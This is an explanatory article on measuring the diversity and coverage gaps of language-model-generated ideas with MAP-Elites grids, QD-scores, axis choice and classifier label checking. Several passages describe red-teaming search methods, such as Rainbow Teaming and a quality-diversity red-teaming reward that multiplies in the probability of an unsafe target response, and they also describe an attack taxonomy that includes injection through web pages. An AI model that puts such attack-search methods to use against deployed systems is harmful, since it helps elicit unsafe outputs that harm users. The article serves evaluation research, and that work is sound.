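# Measuring diversity and coverage gaps in language model generated ideas

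## How a grid shows which ideas a model does not produce

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write hundreds of ideas on request, from research proposals to story plots. Safety teams use this ability for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find inputs that cause unsafe responses. In both cases people want many varied ideas, but variety is hard to judge by reading the output.

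Suppose a model writes 500 proposals for making AI systems safer. No two share a title, and every page contains something new, but all 500 could still be about training the systems differently, with none about monitoring them after release or about the law. Reading the whole list won't reveal this gap, because a reader can only compare the proposals with one another. Someone has to make a separate list of the possible kinds of proposal.

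Robotics researchers had the same difficulty before anyone had it with text. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an earlier project in which an algorithm designed simulated soft robots out of four materials. The designs moved in many different ways but rarely contained one of the materials, which was stiff like bone. The researchers tried many settings and environments to get more designs that used it, with little success. They could at least see which material was underused because they had a list of all four, but no such list exists for ideas.

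The axes of a grid stand for properties that matter to the person measuring, such as an idea's topic and its method, and each combination of values is a *cell*. The *generator* is the language model together with its prompt and settings, since changing any of these can change the output. A *behaviour descriptor* is a function that gives each item its position on the axes. (The word "behaviour" comes from robotics, where the items were machines.) The *archive* is the stored grid, and the item kept in a cell because it scored highest there is that cell's *elite*. *Coverage* is the share of cells that hold at least one item, and the *QD-score*, short for quality-diversity score, is the sum of the elites' quality scores.

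### From robots to text

The method comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science in which programs copy candidate solutions with random changes and keep the better copies, usually those closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that rewarding progress toward a goal can lead a search into dead ends. Their 2008 algorithm, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. To evolve robots that could reach the exit of a simulated maze, it needed significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer to the exit.

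Novelty search selects candidates without regard to their quality. Lehman and Stanley added quality in a variant where candidates compete only with others that behave similarly, so a slow, heavy robot does not have to outrun a light one. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, does this more simply by dividing the space of behaviours into fixed cells and keeping the best candidate found in each. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) then set out a common framework for these algorithms, including the QD-score, which they had introduced the year before.

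In the robot work, the descriptors were things a computer can measure, such as height or weight. Few measurements of that kind matter for text. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) instead had language models judge the kind and quality of each text. In 2024, Rainbow Teaming applied MAP-Elites to red-team attacks. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a web page that Mouret maintains at the French laboratory Loria, lists two prominent later uses: Meta's search for adversarial prompts in its work on Llama 3, and Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for new mathematical results.

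### MAP-Elites on nine cells

This example of the algorithm uses fictional proposals and scores. One axis of the grid is the problem that a safety proposal addresses: deception by the model, misuse by its users, or theft of its weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). The other axis is the method, which can be training, monitoring or law, so the grid has nine cells. A judge scores each proposal from 0 to 10.

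The archive needs a first batch of solutions. Mouret and Clune generate theirs at random, but a language model can propose them instead. Suppose it proposes three ideas. The first, rewarding a model for admitting its errors, is training against deception and scores 6. The second, teaching a model to refuse requests for malware, is training against misuse and scores 7. The third, scanning each conversation for signs of weapon-making, is monitoring for misuse and scores 5.

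After that the algorithm repeatedly picks stored items at random, makes altered copies of them, evaluates the copies, and tries to add them to the grid (Cully, 2021, *Multi-Emitter MAP-Elites*). The evaluation gives each copy a quality score and a position in the grid. A language model makes the altered copies when prompted with a stored proposal and a request for a variation on it. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) does this with mathematics problems, using a grid whose cells are named settings such as "Professional" or "Recreational". An item enters the grid if and only if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the current occupant (Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues, 2024, *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*).

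On the first turn, the random pick is the proposal about admitting errors. The generator varies it by having a second model read the first model's reasoning and flag any conflict with its answer. The judge files the new proposal under deception and monitoring and gives it a 4. That cell is empty, so the proposal goes in despite its poor score, which is called an insertion.

The second pick is the malware proposal. Its variation looks for misuse across all of a user's conversations, since somebody might spread a forbidden request over several days. The parent was about training, but the variation belongs under monitoring because each idea is placed by its own content. It scores 8, so it replaces the conversation scanner, which scored 5, in the archive.

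The third turn starts from the second-model proposal and produces a plan to train the model on pairs of honest and dishonest answers. The plan belongs in the cell for deception and training, and it scores 5. That cell already holds an idea that scored 6, so the algorithm rejects the plan. The plan would have replaced the idea in the neighbouring cell, which scored 4, but the algorithm only compares ideas within the same cell.

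| | Training | Monitoring | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 4 | empty |
| Misuse | 7 | 8 | empty |
| Theft of weights | empty | empty | empty |

Four of the nine cells hold a proposal, so coverage is 4/9, or 44%. For the QD-score, write Q₁ to Q₉ for the best score in each cell, with 0 for an empty one, as Pugh, Soros and Stanley do. Then

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₉ = 6 + 4 + 7 + 8 = 25,

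out of a possible 90. The insertion raised coverage from 3/9 to 4/9 and the QD-score from 18 to 22. The replacement added three more points to the QD-score and left coverage alone, and the rejection changed neither. Recent work such as *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) still uses the same two definitions.

A QD-score of 25 could also come from nine full cells with an average score below 3, so the QD-score alone does not show whether kinds of ideas are missing. Pugh, Soros and Stanley found an example with simulated robots in a maze. Their grid had 1,024 cells, one for each pattern of directions that a robot might face during a run, and the highest possible QD-score was 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs ended between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs ended at about 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, even though they had filled every cell. Many of their cells held robots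 that had never left the maze's main dead end.

QD-score and coverage can move in opposite directions. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) had language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight each other inside a simulated computer. Pooling the archives of four copies of one model gave a higher QD-score than a single search with the same total number of model calls (29.85 against 20.46), but slightly lower coverage (59.0% against 63.0%). Coverage is more relevant for finding missing kinds, and the names of the empty cells are even more useful, because two archives with equal coverage may lack entirely different kinds.

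### How the inventors of MAP-Elites read an empty cell

Mouret and Clune warn that some cells may stay empty, either because nothing could fill them, as when physical laws rule out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because the search failed to find a suitable solution that exists. The nine-cell grid probably has an example of each. Training a model differently does little to stop a thief from copying its weights, so there may be no sensible idea for that cell. The cell for laws against theft is easy to fill, since a statute could set security standards for the computers that store the weights. It is empty only because none of the three turns produced an idea for it.

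Their definition of coverage takes this into account by dividing the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, so an algorithm is not penalized for leaving impossible cells empty. In the example, excluding the one doubtful cell raises coverage from 4/9 (44%) to 4/8 (50%). Donaghy and Rastogi use the simpler convention of dividing by all the cells in the grid, as does the definition of coverage given above. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable unless the papers use the same denominator, even if their axes match.

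Nobody knows in advance which cells can be filled. Mouret and Clune estimated the number by counting every cell that any run of any of their algorithms had filled. This estimate is reasonable for ranking algorithms against each other but works less well for finding omissions, because a cell that every algorithm misses is left out of the count. For ideas, a *reference set*, usually a collection of human work, also shows which cells can be filled and how often they are. A *coverage gap* is a cell or group of cells that the generator leaves empty or fills far less often than the reference set does.

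A grid cannot show that a kind of idea is missing if it has no cell for that kind, whatever denominator is used. A proposal to make AI companies buy insurance might count as law, or it might fit none of the three methods. If it fits none, the grid will not show its absence. Mouret and Clune themselves say one drawback of MAP-Elites is that it cannot add new types of cell while it runs.

### Sorting a sample and searching

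So far the grid has steered the generator, since each new proposal grew out of a stored one, but it can also be used only for measurement. Someone asks for 500 proposals with an ordinary prompt and sorts them into cells, without using any of them to generate new ones. The filled cells show what the generator produces by default, and can be compared with the cells that a MAP-Elites search fills when it pushes the generator further. If a cell is empty after sorting but full after a search, the generator can produce that kind of idea but seldom or never does so with an ordinary prompt.

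For a sorted sample, it is useful to keep the number of items in each cell as well as the elite. Suppose the 500 proposals fall into the same four cells as before, with 290 on training against deception, 130 on training against misuse, 75 on monitoring for misuse and 5 on monitoring for deception. Coverage is still 44%, and an archive of elites would show the cell with 290 proposals and the cell with 5 as equally full. The counts are much less informative after a search, because MAP-Elites picks its parents evenly from the occupied cells and a rare kind therefore gets as many variations as a common one.

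Researchers often sort the output of methods that have no grid of their own into one, so that all methods can be compared on the same scale. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) calls such a grid a "passive archive", which is the field's term for it. A passive archive usually keeps what a method has produced over a whole run, but the paper's experiments cleared it at every measurement and counted only what the method held at the time. The full record seems better for a generator of ideas, because an idea discarded at a later step is still one the generator had.

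Mouret and Clune made this kind of comparison with small neural networks, sorting every network that three other methods had tried into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. MAP-Elites covered significantly more of the grid than any of the three, and random sampling came second. Their explanation is that randomly built networks may cluster in the middle of the grid and rarely land in a corner, while a search can move outwards by altering the networks already nearest the edge. They called their data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment, so the size of the advantage is less reliable than the mechanism.

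In the soft robot experiment, MAP-Elites used the proportion of bone as one axis and found designs that could walk at many levels of bone, from a fast two-legged robot like a rabbit to a slow one like a turtle with a heavy shell. Bony robots were therefore possible, but they were slower at almost every body size, which may explain why an algorithm that rewarded distance covered selected few of them.

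The 2023 work on AI feedback includes a small test with poems by GPT-4 on a grid of five genres by five tones. Sorting 200 poems generated without search into the grid gave an average QD-score of 76, while 200 steps of search gave 130. No poem could score above 10, so the search must have filled at least 13 of the 25 cells on average, while the sorted poems may have filled as few as 8. The search still left some cells empty, including limerick cells, although GPT-4 can write a limerick when asked. The researchers addressed this by naming a genre and a tone in the prompt. An empty cell after a search is therefore stronger evidence of a model's limits than an empty cell after sorting, but it does not prove that the model cannot fill the cell.

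An empty cell may also reflect the particular model more than the difficulty of the cell. Donaghy and Rastogi argue that when a single model writes all the variations, its blind spots become permanent gaps in the archive. In their Core War experiment, four different models working together covered 80.6% of the cells, against 63.0% for one model with the same number of calls. Since four copies of one model did no better than a single search, the gain appears to come from the mixture of models. The result is for game programs, and they leave open whether it carries over to other domains. For ideas, the corresponding check is to repeat the search with a second model and see which empty cells it fills.

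## Choosing the axes that decide what counts as missing

The nine-cell grid sorted safety proposals by problem and method, but someone else could sort the same proposals differently and find different gaps. Suppose a generator writes 100 proposals. A researcher sorts them by topic (deception, misuse, theft of weights, accidents or loss of privacy) and by method (training, testing, monitoring or restricting access). That makes 20 cells, and the proposals fill 18 of them, or 90%. A colleague takes the same 100 proposals and sorts them by who would have to act and when:

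| | Before training | Between training and release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that builds the model | 21 | 48 | 17 |
| Outside researchers | empty | 9 | empty |
| Businesses that use the model | empty | empty | 5 |
| Governments | empty | empty | empty |

This grid has 12 cells, and the proposals fill 5 of them, or 42%. Both grids' coverage figures are correct, but only the colleague's grid shows that none of the proposals requires government action. The first grid misses this because it puts a safety test in the same cell regardless of who runs it.

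Real test collections show the same effect. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a grid of attacks on language models, with four rows for the attacker's aim and six columns for the technique. They placed HarmBench, a public collection of red-team tests, on this grid. HarmBench covers four of the six techniques, two of them only in part, but all its attacks share a single aim. Its coverage is therefore 67% by technique, 25% by aim, and 17% on the full grid of 24 cells.

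Coverage therefore depends on the generator, the axes, the bins and the number of samples. The generator affects only the items, while the person measuring chooses the rest. The number of samples matters because a small sample can miss rare kinds of idea. In the earlier example, 5 of 500 proposals were about monitoring for deception. If that 1% is the true rate, a sample of only 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and the cell would look like a gap.

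### How fine to make the bins

Four axes with ten bins each make 10,000 cells. A hundred ideas can fill at most 100 of them, so coverage cannot exceed 1%, however varied the ideas are. With three bins per axis there are 81 cells, and 100 ideas could fill them all.

An empty cell is informative only when the grid has far fewer cells than there are ideas, because some ideas land in the same cell by chance. If a generator placed 100 ideas at random in a grid of 100 cells, with every cell equally likely, the ideas would fill about 63 cells. With 20 cells, each cell would have only a 0.6% chance of staying empty.

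Very coarse bins have the opposite fault of hiding gaps. Almost any list of proposals fills both halves of an axis divided into "technical" and "non-technical". A reasonable rule is to stop dividing when two ideas in the same cell would be interchangeable for the purpose at hand. No standard exists, and *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes researchers dividing low-dimensional spaces "arbitrarily" and counting the filled bins.

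Voronoi cells are useful when a problem needs many axes, because the number of cells can stay the same whether there are three axes or a thousand. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) fix the number of cells, k, then spread them over the space. Their program scatters many random points and picks k centres. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps. A new item then belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. Someone with 100 ideas and four axes could ask for 25 cells.

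Much of the space may be unreachable, though. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) gives the example of camera pictures, which are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of coloured pixels. If the centres are spread evenly over every arrangement, all the real pictures fall into a few cells and the rest stay empty because no real picture belongs in them. The program can instead use a set of real examples to place the centres. For ideas, those examples should come from a reference set of human work. If they came from the generator's own output, every cell would contain at least one of its ideas, and coverage would be 100% regardless of what was missing.

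Voronoi cells also lack the labels that cells in an ordinary grid have, such as "governments, after release". When a Voronoi cell is empty, someone has to read the human examples near its centre to work out what kind of idea the generator missed.

### Axes from experts

Experts can draw up the axes from what they know of a field. Iyer and colleagues took their four rows from STRIDE, an established list of security threats, and defined their six columns by the model defence that an attack gets around. The grid has a finer list of 507 attack types beneath it. The team wrote 106 of these from the security literature and their own reasoning about threats, although none of the 932 papers they had collected mentioned them. An expert taxonomy is useful for finding gaps because it can include ideas that nobody in the data has produced.

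Experts who define axes by hand leave things out too. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies these methods to sounds, warns that such axes may miss important relationships. Grillotti and Cully describe a robot that pushes an object across a table. If the designer's axes record only where the object ends up, the search collects many end positions but doesn't look for different routes to the same one.

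### Axes that a language model scores

A language model can score qualities such as genre that no formula measures reliably. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF), one model wrote stories about a spy and a politician, and a second model classified each story as romance or horror. The probability the second model assigned to its answer determined the story's position on the axis between the two genres. Other axes ran from happy to tragic endings and, for opinion pieces about eating vegetables, from negative to positive.

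Equal steps in the model's probabilities did not match equal changes in the stories, so the researchers adjusted the bins by hand, making them narrower towards the ends of the axis. They found that this fitted human perception better. Anyone using a model's scores as an axis therefore has to decide where the bins begin and end, and that decision affects which cells are empty.

Over five runs of 2,000 steps, QDAIF had a significantly higher QD-score than all four simpler methods in every story and opinion test. The researchers and some colleagues then judged a sample of the texts without knowing which method produced each one. Their labels for the kind of text agreed with the model's 83% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (80%). But when people scored the quality as well, QDAIF's lead over the simplest method, which reused one fixed prompt, almost disappeared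 (0.772 against 0.767). The human study was small, but it supports the model's sorting more strongly than the size of QDAIF's advantage.

A person still had to choose what the model would score. When the researchers used "hero spy" against "hero politician" as the axis, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, which a writer would care about. The search also did not encourage variation between first and third person, because no axis recorded point of view. The researchers suggested asking language models to propose axes as well.

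### Axes that a language model names

It is now easy to have a language model choose the axes. *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026) has a model name four axes for a writing task, with eight values each, which gives 4,096 combinations. A program then picks combinations that differ on as many axes as possible, and the model writes one text for each. In a typical set of 20, no two combinations share more than two values. Such a set is well spread over the model's own axes, but a model that rarely includes governments in its proposals may also fail to name "who must act" as an axis.

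Robotics offers some evidence on how good such axes are. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write descriptors for tasks such as grasping a mug. They argue that it is easy to get a descriptor that seems relevant from a language model, but hard to get one that both drives the search and gives useful variety. To avoid relying on a single descriptor, they have the model name four moments in a movement and four things to measure, and the search keeps a separate grid for each of the 16 combinations.

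They checked the results by sorting all successful movements along axes written by an expert. For the mug, using the 16 descriptors produced movements in about 376 expert cells, compared with 141 when the model chose a single descriptor. The descriptors may not explain the whole difference, because the single-descriptor runs also had only one quality measure, while the others could choose the best of three.

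Another task, pushing a mug across a table, is more relevant to measurement. The 16-grid search produced about 85,500 successful movements and the single-descriptor search about 4,000. On the axes that the expert thought mattered, the larger collection filled 141 cells and the smaller one 138, so a count about twenty times as large on the model's axes made almost no difference.

However, the expert's axes were not always the best guide for a search. On the mug-grasping task, a search that used them found only about six solutions in the 50 rounds allowed. The researchers explain that expert axes describe meaningful differences but give a search few small steps to follow. Axes that are good for reading a map can therefore be poor for exploring, and a team can use different axes for each.

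### Axes learned from data

Grillotti and Cully's AURORA algorithm learns its own axes, so nobody has to name them. It records raw sensor data from each robot, such as camera images, and trains a program to compress the data into a few numbers, which become the axes. It alternates between searching and retraining the compressor on everything found so far, and recalculates every stored robot's position after each retraining. In three simulated tasks, it did about as well as searches with axes written by hand, and its robots were novel in more respects.

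Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, replaced the compressed images with a fuller description of behaviour, namely how often a robot's controller visits each combination of situation and action. Their method finds the few directions in which the stored controllers differ most, giving more weight to better controllers, and uses these as axes. They tested it on six simulated tasks and scored the results on hand-designed axes. AutoQD had the highest QD-score on all six, beating even a search that used the hand-designed axes.

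On a task with a two-legged walker, AutoQD's learned axes seem to have put too much weight on the feet, and the search missed behaviours such as lifting the legs fully. AutoQD also scored lower than the hand-designed search on a second measure, an estimate of the number of distinct behaviours (8.4 against 10.2), although with three runs each the difference is within the error.

For ideas, the nearest equivalent of sensor data is an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) compresses embeddings of 768 numbers into two axes and, for computer programs, adds features such as length and complexity. It fits the two axes once, on 1,000 reference texts per task, and then freezes them. Otherwise the axes could shift between runs, and an empty region in one run would not match the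 region at the same position in the next.

Learned axes have a serious limitation for finding gaps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* that these axes often capture how the current solutions vary, which may differ from the variety people want. If none of the 100 proposals involves a government, no axis for government involvement will emerge from them. Fitting the axes on human work as well would help, provided that work includes the missing kind.

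### Axes learned from human judgements

People can often say which things are alike without being able to say why. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, use this to learn axes. Their method shows a judge three items and asks which two are most alike and which two differ most. Suppose items 1 and 2 are the most alike and items 1 and 3 the least. Write s₁₂ and s₁₃ for the similarity of their positions on the axes learned so far. The model's probability for the judge's answer is

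P = e^(λs₁₂) ÷ (e^(λs₁₂) + e^(λs₁₃)),

where λ controls how sharply the model distinguishes the two pairs. With λ = 5 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, P is about 95%. Training adjusts the axes to make P as high as possible over all the judge's answers.

The experiments used walking robots and 25,000 triples. A program, rather than people, judged the triples by how long each foot touched the ground, so the researchers knew the true axes and could check whether the method recovered them. On new triples, the learned axes gave both answers correctly between 31% and 72% of the time, depending on the robot. Axes learned by compression alone did so 17% to 37% of the time, and guessing would give 17%. Searches with the true axes still had QD-scores about 2.5 times as high on average.

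Real judges would be slower and less consistent. At ten seconds each, 25,000 triples would take one person about 70 hours, and people may disagree about which items are alike. Ding and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, note that a language model can judge the triples instead, though the axes would then reflect the model's similarity judgements. Judges also compare only the items they are shown. If no triple contains a proposal for a government, the judgements can't show how such proposals differ from other ideas, so the triples should mix human ideas with generated ones.

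### Cells that nothing can fill

Two axes that measure nearly the same thing create cells that no idea can fill. Suppose one axis is the method (training, product use or law) and the other is who acts (developers, customers or governments). If each method is available to only one actor, even a perfect generator can fill only three of the nine cells, so coverage cannot exceed 33%.

The attack grid of Iyer and colleagues shows how hard this is to recognise in practice. One column holds 49 attack types that reach a model through outside material, such as a web page it reads, and 45 of them are in the same row. In three other columns, 87% to 95% of the types are in one row. Five of the 24 cells are empty. The researchers judge that filling two of these would require an attack that gets past two defences at once, and that the other three are coherent kinds of attack missing from the literature.

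Merging the two axes because they are correlated would delete those three gaps along with the two doubtful cells. It is safer to keep both axes, write down before generation which cells look impossible and why, and report coverage with and without those cells.

### What the axes describe

A generator can fill a grid by rewording one idea if the axes describe wording. Length, tone and technical level are easy to measure, but a single proposal for testing models before release can be short or long, cautious or urgent, plain or technical. Axes of form suited *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) because it studied which prompt formats work. Its axes included the number of worked examples in a prompt and the number of reasoning steps the prompt requested. On a logic task, MAP-Elites filled 84% to 100% of the cells, depending on the model. Coverage was 20% when only prompts that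 solved more than 55% of the problems were counted, and none of those prompts had worked examples. The higher coverage showed that the search could write prompts in many formats, but it was weak evidence that those formats were useful.

Red teamers also choose whether the axes describe the attack or the target's response. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (Yadav, 2026) gives a close parallel from ordinary software testing. A language model read an airline's rules for its AI customer-service agent and filled a complete grid of 90 test conversations, one for each combination of 30 requirements and three kinds of scenario. Yadav then damaged the agent in seven ways to see whether the tests would detect the damage.

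One change deleted the rule about cancelling within 24 hours. None of the 90 conversations traced back to that rule, so the full grid had no cell for it. Another change made the agent transfer every customer to a human. On a separate set of hand-written tasks, transfers rose from 36% to 84% of conversations, but the grid classified the request in each test and had no axis for what the agent did. The overall pass rate on the 90 tests did fall by 14 points, which indicated a problem but not its location. Yadav recommends adding axes for behaviour, such as whether a conversation ends in a transfer, but has not yet tested them.

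The same reasoning applies to attacks. Fifty attacks on different topics and in different styles fill many cells of a grid that describes attacks, yet all fifty could draw the same kind of response, such as a list of instructions, and never cause the target to misuse a tool. A grid of attacks is right for finding what the generator fails to write, while a grid of responses is better for finding which failures of the target remain untested. However, which cells are empty in a grid of responses also depends on the target, so a new version of the target can fill or empty cells even if the attacks stay the same.

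### An "other" category

In QDAIF's poetry test, GPT-4 had to assign each poem to the closest of five genres: haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn. It had no "none of these" option, so a poem in free verse would have been labelled as one of the five. Forced choices like this make a grid look complete because new kinds of items are counted under existing categories.

An "other" value on each axis prevents this and helps the researcher find kinds that the taxonomy lacks. Suppose 9 of the 100 proposals fit none of the four methods, and 6 of those would require AI companies to buy insurance. Insurance should then become its own value, and the researcher should sort all the proposals again. The coverage figure should exclude "other", because a proposal sorted there does not show that the generator has produced any particular kind.

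Very broad categories can unintentionally lump distinct ideas together, as an "other" category does. Iyer and colleagues found that 60 of their 507 attack types were "catch-alls", each containing ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest contained 126. A crowded cell may therefore need splitting even when the "other" category is nearly empty.

Sorting the generator's output into the grid can reveal only kinds of ideas that the generator produces. Sorting the human reference set into the same grid is more useful, because a human idea that ends up in "other" may belong to a kind that both the taxonomy and the generator lack. Neither check reveals a missing axis. For example, all 100 proposals could fit under topic and method, with nothing in "other", even though the grid has no axis for who must act.

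### Choosing axes for a particular decision

People can guard against a missing axis by starting from the decision that the map must inform and writing it down before generating any ideas. A foundation might write: "We will pay for work on the kinds of safety proposal that the model did not suggest, and we can fund companies, universities and advisers to governments." The map then clearly needs an axis for who must act, but not one for the proposal's tone. Writing the decision down first also stops people from trying several grids and keeping the one with the most convenient figure.

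The foundation should next draft two or three axes, with few enough values that the planned sample could fill every cell several times over. Experts and a language model can suggest them. The foundation should then try the axes on perhaps 60 human proposals that nobody looked at while drafting. If many fall into "other", the values are incomplete, and if nearly all fall into one bin, the axis barely separates the proposals. People can also judge similarity within triples of these proposals, to check whether those that seem alike to them lie close together on the grid. Ding and colleagues found that when their learned axes predicted such held-out judgements well, searches using those axes performed nearly as well as searches using the true axes.

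Vassiliades and colleagues add a test of usefulness, because coverage depends on the chosen space and bins and does not show whether a collection has the right variety for its task. They tested collections of robots that had learned to cross an open maze in 16 different versions of that maze, each with all but one route blocked, to see whether each collection included a robot that could still get through. The foundation could similarly list a few setbacks, such as a company refusing to cooperate, and check whether any proposal in the archive would still work.

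Finally, someone else should draft a second set of axes without seeing the results, then repeat the analysis. Comparisons between methods can change with the measure. In *QED* (2020), a study of robot swarms, four searches with different descriptors had similar average distances between their solutions (0.60 to 0.62), but their coverage scores on a common grid ranged from 26 to 55. For the 100 proposals, the foundation should report both figures, 90% by topic and method and 42% by actor and timing, because their average would be meaningless. The foundation's written decision already establishes that the empty row for governments matters.

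## Placing each item in a cell and checking the labels

Once the foundation has chosen its axes, it has to place each idea on them. One person can sort 60 human proposals in an afternoon, but 10,000 generated ideas are usually sorted by a language model, whose mistakes affect which cells look empty.

### Measured and prescribed cells

An idea has a *measured descriptor* when a classifier, meaning any procedure that sorts items into fixed categories, assigns it to a cell based on its finished text. It has a *prescribed descriptor* when a person or a search program picks the cell first and asks the generator for an idea that fits it, such as a law against theft of weights. The result then counts towards that cell.

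The nine-cell example used measured descriptors, so a variation on a training proposal could be placed in a monitoring cell. *EliteReplay* (2026), a quality-diversity method for training language models, also uses measured descriptors. When the task is to write a database query, a separate model describes queries already known to work, lists the approaches they use, and assigns approaches to each new query. This model is instructed not to solve the task itself and to describe a query's structure, never its wording or formatting.

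Telling the model which cell to fill helps a search because random variation might never reach that cell. In the poetry test of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, naming a genre and a tone helped fill the empty cells, but the search then scored about the same as asking GPT-4 for poems of randomly chosen genres and tones, so most of the benefit seems to have come from naming the cell.

Requesting ideas for specific cells also hides which kinds of ideas the generator leaves out by default. If someone requests ten ideas for each of 49 cells and counts each idea in the cell it was requested for, coverage is 100% by construction. This result shows at most that the generator can write each kind on request. To find the kinds it leaves out, researchers need to use an ordinary prompt and place each idea by its measured descriptors.

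Even the weaker conclusion needs a check, because a generator may not follow the instruction. Asked for a law against theft of weights, it might describe better encryption and add a sentence about regulators. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine the two kinds of descriptor to deal with this. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. They prescribe a cell to the attacking model, then have judge models measure the result. The attacking model's reward is

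reward = P(right category) × P(right style) × P(unsafe response),

averaged over the target's responses. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the style probability drops to 0.2, the reward falls to 0.16, however unsafe the response. The archive files each attack by its measured cell, whereas Rainbow Teaming relies on prescribed ones.

A specialised model existed for judging risk category, but the team knew of none for attack style, so they prompted general-purpose models to judge it. Training with a judge rewards any output the judge accepts, including outputs it mislabels, so it is safer to do the final grid count with a judge that wasn't used in training.

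### How wrong labels hide an empty cell

Suppose a classifier sorts 10,000 ideas into 49 cells and gets 5% of them wrong, with the errors spread evenly. That makes 500 wrong labels, and each could fall into any of the 48 cells where the idea does not belong. A cell for which the generator wrote nothing therefore receives

10,000 × 0.05 ÷ 48 ≈ 10.4

false entries on average. The chance that it receives none, and so still looks empty, is about 0.003%. If 20 of the 49 cells were truly empty, real coverage would be 59%, but the grid would almost certainly show 100%.

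Collecting more ideas makes empty cells harder to detect, because the number of false entries grows in proportion to the sample. With 500 ideas, a truly empty cell would receive 0.5 false entries on average and would look empty 59% of the time. With 10,000 ideas, the classifier would need an error rate of about 0.33% for that cell to have even a 50% chance of looking empty.

Labeling errors distort the counts of rare kinds of ideas as well as absent ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Pinterest, where a language model looks for rare rule-breaking posts. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of all flagged posts are false alarms. The 49-cell grid has almost the same rates. Each cell wrongly receives 5% ÷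 48, or about 0.1%, of the ideas that belong elsewhere, so a cell with 10 real ideas would show about 20.

### How wrong labels create a gap

Labelling errors are seldom spread evenly across categories. *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a study of sorting medical records by diagnosis code, found that many errors on rare groups of codes came from choosing a frequent group instead, and that results for the rare groups stayed unreliable even when overall accuracy rose. In *Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (2025), a language model labelled descriptions of how people behave in an emergency. It was right on 89% of the 44 cases where two human labellers agreed, and its errors were concentrated in the less common behaviours.

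Errors of this kind move ideas from small cells into large ones. If the generator wrote five ideas of a rare type and the classifier mislabels 60% of that type as belonging to a crowded neighbouring cell, there is an 8% chance that it mislabels all five and the rare cell looks empty.

If a classifier never uses a category, that category will look empty even when items belong in it. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, studied the sorting of 6,639 reported AI incidents into 20 security risks. One of their classifiers never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the incidents in a set checked by a person belonged there. It put those incidents into the 20 risks instead, so it overcounted some of those risks. Another model identified 49% of the out-of-scope incidents.

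A cell may be empty because the classifier puts ideas that belong there in other cells. An empty cell has no generated ideas to check, so a better test is to run the classifier on several human proposals that clearly belong in it. If the classifier files laws against theft under monitoring, for example, the empty cell is not evidence that the generator failed to produce such ideas.

### Comparing the classifier with people

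The usual way to check a model's labels is to have people label a sample of the same ideas and compare the two sets. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when most ideas fall outside a category. Suppose a person puts 10 of 100 ideas in the government row and the model also puts 10 there, but only 5 are the same ideas. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 ideas that both left out of the row, which is 90% agreement, even though the model found only half of the ideas the person put there.

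*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Both labellers put 10% of ideas in the row, so they would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time by chance. They agreed 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Kappa for the whole grid can be high even if the classifier misses every item in one cell. In the earlier sample of 500 proposals, only 5 were about monitoring for deception. If a classifier filed those 5 under monitoring for misuse and got everything else right, kappa would be 0.98, but one of the four kinds would appear to be absent from the sample. Each cell therefore needs its own *precision*, the share of items placed there that belong there, and *recall*, the share of items belonging there that the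 classifier finds.

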